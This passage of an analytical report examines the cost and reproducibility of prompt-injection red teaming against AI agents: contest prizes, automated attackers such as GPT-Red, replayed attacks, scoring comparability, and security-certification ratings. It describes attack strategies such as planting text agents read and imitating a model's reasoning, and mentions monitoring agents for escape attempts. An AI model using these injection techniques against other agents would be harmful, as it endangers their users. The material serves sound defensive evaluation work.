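| LLMail-Inject, first phase | $10,000 | $16 | $250 | 3 cents | about $3 |

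The scenario column mixes units. A scenario in the Arena covered up to 13 models, so the prizes come to about $80 for each combination of scenario and model. In LLMail-Inject, the $250 is the cost of one combination of level, defense and model.

The cost per successful attack depends heavily on the model. At 15 cents per attempt, a successful attack in the Arena cost under $2 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about $29 against Claude Opus 4.5. Developers should expect to pay more for each new successful attack as their models improve.

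Few participants won AgentDojo prizes. Nasr and colleagues list seven prizes for the top scorers, from $250 to $8,000, which add up to $14,600. The $200 prizes for the shortest text on each of the 40 challenges would bring the total to $22,600. This differs from the advertised figure, which the organizers may have rounded, or they may not have paid every prize. Even if they did, at most 47 people won money, and more than 450 participants were unpaid.

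### Unpaid time

Contest organizers don't publish how many hours people spent, so the cost can only be estimated roughly. If each of the Arena's 271,588 attempts took two minutes, entrants worked about 9,000 hours and earned an average of about $4.40 an hour from the prize pool. At $30 an hour, the same work would have cost about $270,000, nearly seven times the pool. The two minutes are a guess, since someone pasting a known template needs a few seconds and someone working on a new idea may need an hour.

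According to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* in Forbes' Bosnian edition, one successful entrant, a security engineer named Bettridge, earned $10,000 in almost a year from more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform, or less than $10 per challenge. He had a full-time job at a game company and started doing the challenges because he enjoyed watching models fail.

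People also enter contests to learn, to build a reputation or to get paid work later. A company can't count on this enthusiasm if nobody has heard of its product. Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 members, but the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people engaged (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

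Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker may have to plant text on a website or in a forum post that the agent will read. Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites the best performers to work on tests for customers.

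Its newest contest, which opened in October 2026, had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, 7.5 times the pool of the first Arena. Scarcer talent could explain part of the increase, but so could more scenarios or a wish for publicity at the platform's relaunch.

Forbes reports that Gray Swan, the organizer, uses the attacks people write to train Shade, its automated attacker, and a filter that it sells. Entrants who win no prize money therefore still contribute to commercial products. Sponsors receive attacks on their own models, which they can use for training, so part of what they pay for is data.

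### Scenarios, model usage and judging

Someone has to build each scenario before anyone can attack it. Dziemian and colleagues copied real open-source projects for the Arena's coding scenarios. For the computer-use agents, they built small websites, such as a booking system and a dashboard for content moderators. If each scenario took an engineer two days to build and test, all 41 would have taken 82 working days, or about four months for one person.

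The AgentDojo contest avoided most of this work by using scenarios from an existing benchmark. Other teams can now do the same with the Arena, because its organizers released the software. But a contest against a company's own product needs scenarios that match its tools and data, and the company can't download those.

More capable agents also make the environments more expensive, because they require precautions that a text-only chatbot didn't. Gray Swan and outside testers attack the company's simulated environments to see whether an agent could escape, and the company monitors the agents during a contest for signs of escape.

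Every attempt also runs a model, often several times, because an agent may call many tools before it finishes. The Arena's attempts would have cost about $2,700 at one cent each, or $27,000 at ten cents each, which is two thirds of the prize pool. Long reasoning raises the price, and some models in the AgentDojo contest could use up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

The Arena had less to judge because entrants could test a text before submitting it, and only about a quarter of the attempts went to the judges. Software can judge attacks cheaply but makes mistakes, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand and had people decide appeals. At five minutes each, checking the Arena's 8,648 successes by hand would take one person about 720 hours, or 18 working weeks.

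The delay from human red teaming can be a bigger drawback than the labor. The Arena ran for three weeks, and its organizers published their analysis months later. During the contest, one model's count of successful attacks stopped rising while the model was temporarily unavailable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 before its bug bounty was ready. Developers have to either delay a release until people finish testing or get the results after customers have started using the model.

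### What experts charge

Paying experts by the hour means they don't work unpaid, but companies rarely publish their rates or contract sizes for AI red teaming. The closest first-hand figure comes from the university network test, where researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. That is at most $200 an hour for anyone who worked the full ten hours, and the work was ordinary network security, not prompt injection.

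At that rate, the more than 5,000 hours that outside testers spent on GPT-5 would have cost about $1 million. OpenAI may have paid much less, and the hours probably covered risks other than prompt injection. The 2024 jailbreak study allowed each person 30 minutes per request for 240 requests. One pass through the requests for a single defense could take 120 hours and cost $24,000 at the same rate.

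Experts can still be cheaper than a crowd if the question is narrow. Five experts working ten hours each at $200 an hour would cost $10,000, the same as the prize pool for the first phase of LLMail-Inject. The customer would not need a public website or an appeals process, but would have to choose the experts well.

### Building an automated attacker and running it again

An automated attacker has a fixed cost to build and a marginal cost for each additional test. The fixed cost of the search algorithm in the AgentDojo study was modest, because Nasr and colleagues based the algorithm on open-source software and used a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write the attack texts.

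The marginal cost of the search came from its queries, up to 800 per scenario. Assuming a query cost five cents, including writing and grading the text, a full run would cost $40 per scenario, or $3,200 for all 80. That is in the same range as the Arena, where prizes came to about $80 for each scenario and model, so prize money alone doesn't make people much more expensive than a program.

Weak defenses cost less to break. In the scenarios that the search broke, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the 32 combinations of model and defense. A tester could stop at the first success and pay a few dollars. Scenarios where every attempt fails cost the most, because the search uses its whole budget.

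Automated attack programs also differ greatly in how many queries they need. Shi and colleagues ran several against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in a calendar scenario. One, based on Tree of Attacks, needed 4,320 queries to find a text that worked on all the test conversations. Another, which adds random tokens and keeps those that help, needed 125,188 queries to find a text that worked on 98.6 percent. They estimated that a highly successful text against the Flash version would cost an attacker less than $10, excluding the work of building the attack programs and the test conversations.

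GPT-Red has a much higher fixed cost. Wallace and colleagues used about as much computing power to train it as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest safety training run ever documented, but don't give its cost in dollars. Once trained, GPT-Red could attack new models and unfamiliar scenarios without being rebuilt. In a test on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, it applied lessons from earlier tasks to later ones and kept making progress on the harder tasks after GPT-5.5 stalled.

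If an attacker costs F to build and m for each test, the average cost of n tests is

F/n + m

because the fixed cost is spread over all of them. If a human test costs h, the automated attacker becomes cheaper once n is greater than F/(h − m). Suppose building the attacker costs $1 million, running it costs $5,000, and a human test costs $100,000. The attacker pays for itself on the eleventh test. A developer who tests every week gets there in less than three months, but a startup with two releases a year would need more than five years.

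The formula leaves out two things about GPT-Red. The fixed cost recurs as models improve, since OpenAI trained several earlier versions over about six months and plans to train stronger ones. OpenAI also uses the attacks to train its production models and would have had to pay for some of that training data anyway, so part of the cost should be counted as spending on the defense rather than on the test.

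### Google DeepMind's case for automation

Shi and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had come to rely on automated attacks because its staff could not keep up by hand. The staff had found the first successful indirect injections against Gemini manually, but the model's behavior varied between runs and new versions arrived quickly. Writing attacks by hand was also slow, and the results might cover only a small part of what an attacker could try.

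One of Google's experiments shows why a new version needs a new test. Google collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0. They succeeded 92 percent of the time on that model but only 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the attack programs could adapt to Gemini 2.5, the best attack in one scenario succeeded 94.6 percent of the time. Replaying the old prompts was the cheapest test, but it underestimated how vulnerable the new model was. Human red teamers could also have adapted their attacks, but Google would have had to pay them again for every version.

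To train Gemini 2.5, Google also needed far more attacks than a small team of experts could write at a reasonable price. It used a program that rewrote successful attacks for new situations, and trained the model on the many thousands this produced.

This is a convincing argument for running routine tests with programs, but it doesn't show that programs find everything people would. The search in the AgentDojo study, for example, missed nine scenarios that people broke. Shi and colleagues accept that manual testing "remains valuable".

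The cost per success also makes programs look better than they are, because thousands of successes can come from a few tricks, as in the experiment that Help Net Security described. The cost per new kind of weakness would be a better measure, but someone has to decide which attacks are really different, and the contests' organizers don't report it. Nasr and colleagues caution that comparing the number of attempts can make programs look worse than they are, because programs often make far more attempts than people but may still finish sooner.

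Some of the savings also depend on earlier human work. If Gray Swan's contests stopped, Shade's tests would stay cheap, but Shade would have no new human ideas to learn from.

### Who can afford which test

A university group that proposes a defense can rarely pay for a contest, and the cost of model usage limits even its automated tests. Nasr and colleagues advise academics to spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, and to release code and a simple interface so that others can attack it. Testing by hand takes only the researchers' time, and they know better than anyone where their defense might be weak. But they also want it to survive, so two groups attacking each other's defenses would probably get more honest results in the same amount of time.

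A startup can usually afford an existing search program and a few days of expert time. It can't use GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps internal (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026), but it can give a good commercial model trial queries, which made GPT-5.5 a much better attacker. Startups often buy their model from a large developer that has already tested it, so they should spend the expert hours on the parts they added, such as their own tools and the places where strangers can write.

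A frontier developer can afford every kind of test. If the four sponsors of Gray Swan's newest contest split the prizes equally, each paid $75,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. These companies can also pay for private contests, in which Gray Swan gives vetted people under nondisclosure agreements access to models that sometimes have no safeguards. Their human testing is more likely limited by skilled attackers' time than by money, because the companies compete for the same small group of people, who need time to attack each new model.

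## Repeating a human evaluation

Even a developer with plenty of money and access to skilled attackers can't run the same human test twice. The participants have learned from it, other people know their attacks, the model has probably changed, and a new group of attackers will differ in skill.

Any of these changes can look like a change in the defense. Suppose attackers break a defense in 8 of 20 scenarios in spring and 4 of 20 in autumn. The developer may have improved the defense, or the best attacker from spring may not have taken part in autumn. Bringing back the same people doesn't solve the problem, because they start the second test knowing what worked in the first.

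The model originally tested may also no longer be available. People attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena in late 2025, and by September 2026 Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. Outsiders can repeat a test on a commercial model only while the company still offers that version, but anyone can keep a copy of a freely downloadable model.

Testers can replay recorded attacks, hold new contests with new scenarios, or specify the test conditions precisely enough for a second team to follow them.

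### Replaying recorded attacks

Replaying saved attacks costs little and takes hours instead of weeks. After the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues saved 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against 15 models. Anyone with the attack texts and scenarios can run them against a new model and get a comparable success rate.

The number is hard to interpret because attacks often fail when repeated on the same model they worked on before. Models choose their words partly at random, so a text can work once and fail the next time. Saving only successful texts makes this worse. Suppose people submit 100 good texts that work 80 percent of the time and 900 poor ones that work 5 percent of the time. On the first try, about 80 good texts and 45 poor ones succeed, and the organizers save all 125. When they run these again on the same model, about 66 succeed, or 53 percent.

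In this example, a new model that let through half of the saved attacks would be no better than the old one. Testers should therefore run each attack several times on its original target before saving it, to get a baseline for later models. Dziemian and colleagues say that they would prefer repeated runs but that the size of the contest made them impractical.

The mix of saved attacks also affects the result. More than half of the 2,679 were attacks on five of the weaker models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Amazon's two Nova models, Qwen3 VL and DeepSeek V3.1. Another 23 percent were attacks on the five Claude and GPT models. Attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones, so much of the set is a poor test of a strong new model.

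A model that took part in the contest is also at a disadvantage, because some of the saved attacks were aimed at it. The replayed attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 about 67 times, or 2.5 percent of the time. At least 22 of these successes came from the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 in the contest. Without those 44, the success rate would be at most about 1.7 percent. A later model with the same resistance would therefore appear about a third better.

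Larger differences are more trustworthy. The attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. Even if all 344 texts aimed at Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on it again, the other texts would still have succeeded against it 37 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro is clearly better at resisting these texts, though the replay can't show how it would do against new ones.

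### GPT-5.6 and the saved attacks

Wallace and colleagues reran recorded Arena attacks on GPT-5.6. The scoring software marked one attack as successful, but a person who read the result found a grading mistake, so none had worked. When GPT-Red attacked the same model in a copy of the Arena, it succeeded in just under 4 percent of attempts.

If OpenAI replayed all 2,679 texts, the rule of three puts the true success rate for texts like these below about 0.11 percent. GPT-Red's rate was more than 30 times that limit. A developer who had only the replay results would have concluded that GPT-5.6 was nearly immune to prompt injection in these scenarios.

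Wallace and colleagues note that their test of GPT-Red left out the protections OpenAI puts around the model in its products, so real attackers should succeed less often. That makes 4 percent a poor estimate of the risk to customers. The missing protections don't explain the gap between the two tests, which comes from the difference in attackers.

GPT-5.6 may have resisted the old texts because it had trained on similar ones. Wallace and colleagues count the human attacks as held out from training, but GPT-5.6 had trained on many attacks by GPT-Red, including texts that imitate the model's own reasoning. Imitating the model's reasoning was also the most successful strategy among people in the Arena. In a test of direct injections that used this strategy, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent.

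GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on Gray Swan's newer set of recorded attacks. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a set of attacks can lose most of its value in less than a year.

### How a human attack becomes a static one

In the Arena, a competitor wrote a text, read the agent's reply, and changed the text until it worked. The organizers saved the final wording. That wording worked on one model in late 2025, but when it is reused on a new model, no competitor reads the reply and tries something else.

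Some prompt injections imitate a model's reasoning. If one fails on a new model, a human red teamer could look for that model's reasoning format and copy it, but rerunning the saved text would only test the old format.

Google saw the same problem with Gemini, where replaying old prompts made a new version look far less vulnerable than it was to adaptive attacks. Replaying human-written attacks therefore doesn't count as human red teaming.

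Saved attacks are still useful. A developer should replay them after every update, because any that succeed prove that the new model has an old weakness. They are also good starting points for new attacks. Rewriting made AgentDojo's fixed injection text far more successful, so the best human attacks should be a much stronger test after a person or program revises them.

Organizers also have to decide whether to publish the attack texts. Publishing them lets outsiders check the results, but it also lets developers train on them, which makes a good score meaningless. As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues published the scenarios and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had not worked on any commercial model, and offered to run the full set for others on request. Companies that took part can train on the attacks made against their own models, so the full set should lose its value fastest for the models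 that most people want to compare.

### Contests with new scenarios

Fresh attacks need new people or at least new problems. Dziemian and colleagues promised to repeat the Arena every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models each time. They planned several changes for the next round:

- running models both with and without extended reasoning
- basing more of the scenarios on records of real agents at work
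- balancing the number of scenarios for each kind of agent
- spreading attackers' effort more evenly across models and scenarios

Each of these changes would make the contest a better test but would also make the new scores harder to compare with the old ones. For example, attacks succeeded less often in the Arena's coding scenarios, which came from real transcripts, than in the partly simulated ones. If the organizers replaced simulated scenarios with real ones, the average success rate might fall even if the models had not improved.

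CAISI, the US government center that helped analyze the Arena's data, considers this kind of change necessary. Real attackers keep looking for new methods and fit them to particular targets, so a fixed test gradually stops measuring what they can do. CAISI says a contest shows what kinds of attack dedicated people can find, especially against models that already resist known attacks. It also expects to use the entrants' strategies to improve its own tests and to advise on the design of later contests.

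CAISI adds that differences between models in a contest can help users judge which models are riskier. This is reasonable for models in the same round, where people with the same skills attacked the same scenarios, but scores from different rounds may not be comparable.

Gray Swan's contest changed considerably when it relaunched in October 2026. The new contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offers $300,000 in prizes, up from $40,000 for the first Arena, and releases new scenarios each week through November 2. According to Kahn, the rules require a person to direct each agent during the test, and the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

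The models may also be protected differently. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the public contests use models with guardrails. The organizers of the first Arena had asked companies to switch off their filters. The published account doesn't make clear whether Fredrikson's "guardrails" include filters or only the developers' safety training. If they include filters, the new contest tests finished products, while the old one tested models alone. Otherwise, the two contests are more similar.

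### Comparing scores from different rounds

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) study when two attack success rates can be compared. They give the example of a medical trial. If 65 percent of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40 percent survive three years on the old one, the new drug may be no better, because the figures measure different things. Adding patients would make both figures more precise but not comparable.

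They consider a comparison fair only if the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. To define the quantity, testers have to state what counts as success, how they combine many attempts into one rate, which goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attackers' resources and information.

In the Arena, attackers also had to hide what the agent had done, which roughly halved their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A later contest without that requirement could produce nearly twice the success rate for the same model.

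Small settings can also matter, such as how randomly the model chooses its words. Chouldechova and colleagues varied this setting while attacking a model with 100 harmful requests. The average chance of success on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the chances for individual requests changed a great deal. Resending a failed text is useless if the model always gives the same reply, but it may eventually work if the replies vary. Two tests with different settings could therefore find the same success rate for one attempt and different rates for 100.

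Organizers could make rounds more comparable by including an old model in each new round. Suppose attackers succeed in 4 percent of attempts on an old model in round one, and in 1 percent of attempts on a new model in round two. The new model looks four times as hard to attack. But if the old model is also in round two and attackers succeed in only 2 percent of attempts on it, round two was harder for attackers, and the new model is only about twice as hard to attack. Anthropic's bug bounty for Claude Sonnet 5 allowed this kind of comparison by including the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

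This method probably makes new models look more robust than they are, because people have had longer to learn how to attack the old one. Hiding the models' names helps only a little, since an attack template known to work on a model will still work when its name is hidden. Adding several old models from different companies would at least show whether their results all shift by a similar amount.

A large enough change is convincing without any of this. Fredrikson told Kahn that in Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, people could usually break even the most resistant models within about a day. In the Arena, about a year later, attackers had two weeks and failed to break Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios. The tasks and the crowd were different, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though they could easily explain a change as small as 1.0 to 0.7 percent.

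### How security laboratories rate an attack

Laboratories that certify chips and other security products have a similar problem, because they must judge a product from the attempts of a few people. Many work under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of computer products. Under its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators rate the "attack potential" that a successful attack requires, a measure of the attacker's effort and resources.

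EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, a supplement for one type of secure system, lists five factors in the rating: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to attack it, and equipment. Evaluators give points for each factor and add them up, so a higher total means a harder attack. The smartcard industry's version gives separate points for finding an attack and for using it again on another card. The table gives the ranges for three factors from slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices.

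| Factor | General method | Smartcards, finding the attack | Smartcards, reusing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 (under a day) to 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day) to 10 (over four months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

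Separating the two stages would be useful for prompt injection, where finding an attack can take weeks but reusing it takes seconds. The Arena's simulation template worked in 21 scenarios with small wording changes, so anyone with a copy could use it.

The smartcard method then adds the two stages together. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) justifies this by saying that both stages make up the complete attack. For prompt injection, the total would hide the most important difference, which is whether an attack is hard to find or hard to repeat. On the three factors in the table, an attack that several experts needed more than four months and critical secrets to find, but that anyone could then paste, would score 25 points. An attack that anyone could find in a day, but that took several experts months and critical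 secrets to repeat on each card, would score 22. The first is far more dangerous once someone publishes it, yet it gets the higher score. A report on prompt injection should give the two ratings separately.

Certification also limits a laboratory to claiming that a product withstood attackers up to a stated level. Evaluators are not expected to test for weaknesses that would take more effort to exploit than the certified level covers, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022). A company could describe its defense in the same way, for example by saying that it withstood five experienced people for 40 hours each, instead of calling it robust.

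The Swedish body also wants laboratories to repeat their search of public databases for known weaknesses if 30 days or more pass between that search and the final report. Prompt injection testers could similarly replay newly published attacks just before they release their results. Otherwise, a test finished in March could miss a template published in April.

The ratings would not transfer directly to language models. Evaluators use separate guidance for particular types of product, such as *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and language models would need their own. GlobalPlatform points out that smartcards often can't be updated, while connected devices get regular patches. Commercial models are more like connected devices, so a rating might be out of date within weeks. Evaluators also have to judge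 who counts as an expert, and prompt injection has few accepted qualifications.

### What to fix before the test starts

A protocol can deal with some of this by measuring testers' skill instead of describing it. Before the real test, every tester could attack the same older defense, and the report could state in how many scenarios each person broke it. A second team with similar results would be a fair replacement for the first. Evaluators would have to change the older defense from time to time as people learned to beat it.

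Testers should also set the hours and the stopping rule in advance. According to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work each task needs, so that laboratories can plan a test of fixed length. Without a fixed length, a developer could end the test while the defense was still holding. If an attack has a 1 in 200 chance of working on each independent try, testers have a 39 percent chance of seeing it work at least once in 100 tries and 87 percent in 400.

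Two teams with the same skill and hours can get different results if only one can see the agent's replies or knows how the defense works. A report on the evaluation should therefore state what testers could read, how many queries they could make, and what they knew about the defense.

It should also describe how the testers judged success. Jain, in *Securing Agents in the Wild*, a talk about a large contest between attackers and defenders, warned that keyword matching and simple language-model judges often count safe refusals as successful attacks. Such errors matter most for strong defenses, because one false success among three changes the result much more than one among 300.

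Finally, the report should include every failed attempt, with its author, time and scenario. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an unbroken scenario withstood 500 attempts or five. For Opus 4.5, the Arena paper doesn't give the number of attempts on each unbroken scenario.

### Advice for people who design defenses

Before any contest, designers can make a defense easier to retest. Nasr and colleagues advise them to attack their own defense by hand, publish its code with a simple interface that others can use to attack it, and tell human testers how it works.

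The designer should have tried as hard as possible to break the defense and failed. Nasr and colleagues also warn against designing a defense to beat a particular automated attack. Withstanding that attack is necessary but not enough to show that the defense is strong.

Publishing a defense makes a human test of it much easier to repeat. If the defense also runs on a freely downloadable model, a stranger can attack exactly the same system two years later. Nobody has to gather the original testers again, and one new working attack is enough to correct the original claim.

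People in the AgentDojo contest did not know that a defense might be present, so their failures are weak evidence that the defenses worked. A company that wants to keep its filter secret could explain it to testers under a nondisclosure agreement. The testers' failures would then be stronger evidence that the filter works, though outsiders would have to trust the company's account of the test.

### A report that a reader could check

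In this invented example, a company has added a filter to its email assistant and wants to know how well the filter withstands human attackers. The company publishes the following description with its results.

| Item | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Target | Exact versions of the model and filter, with all settings, unchanged during the test |
| Scenarios | 20, published with the software that runs them |
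| Testers | Five paid testers, with each person's results on an older defense |
| Time | One hour per person on each scenario with the filter, and one hour without it, in random order |
| Access | Testers see the agent's replies and whether the filter blocked the text |
| Knowledge | Testers have the filter's design and code |
| Success | The assistant sends the forbidden email; a person checks every success |
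| Stopping rule | Testers use the full hour, even after a success |
| Records | Every attempt, with tester, time and outcome, available to outside reviewers |

The testers made 4,000 attempts with the filter on. The software counted 25 successes, but a person rejected three, leaving 22, or 0.55 percent. The testers broke 4 of the 20 scenarios with the filter on and 15 with it off. The report then shows who broke which scenarios with the filter on.

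| Tester | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 |
| B | 1 and 4 |
| C | 1 |
| D | None |
| E | None |

This table shows how much the result depends on the testers. One tester chosen at random would have broken 1.2 scenarios on average, two would have broken 2.1, three 2.8 and four 3.4. All five together broke 4. The fifth tester added 0.6 scenarios on average, so a sixth would probably have found something new. If the company had hired only D and E, it would have reported that the filter stopped every attack.

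The company can use the log of attempts to judge how much to trust the 16 unbroken scenarios. Suppose the least attacked of them received 150 attempts. By the rule of three, the true success rate could be as high as 2 percent, even if the attempts were independent. The company can report that five people who knew the design failed to break this scenario in five hours, but it can't call the scenario safe.

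The report also lists how long each tester took to find a working text and how often that text worked when the company ran it 20 more times. If tester A's best text took 50 minutes to find and worked in 16 of the 20 reruns, anyone who copied it would have a reliable attack. A text that took five minutes to find and worked in one of the 20 reruns would be a smaller threat to each user, but a nuisance if someone sent it to thousands of people.

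Suppose a second company hires five other people and follows the same description. They break six scenarios with the filter on, including three of the four that the first team broke. Together the two teams have broken seven scenarios, and their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many more can be broken. The second team found three quarters of the scenarios that the first team broke. If it also found three quarters of all the breakable ones, there would be eight in total.

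That estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every breakable scenario was equally easy to break. Teams that know the same tricks will find the same scenarios and miss the hardest ones, so the true number is probably higher than eight.
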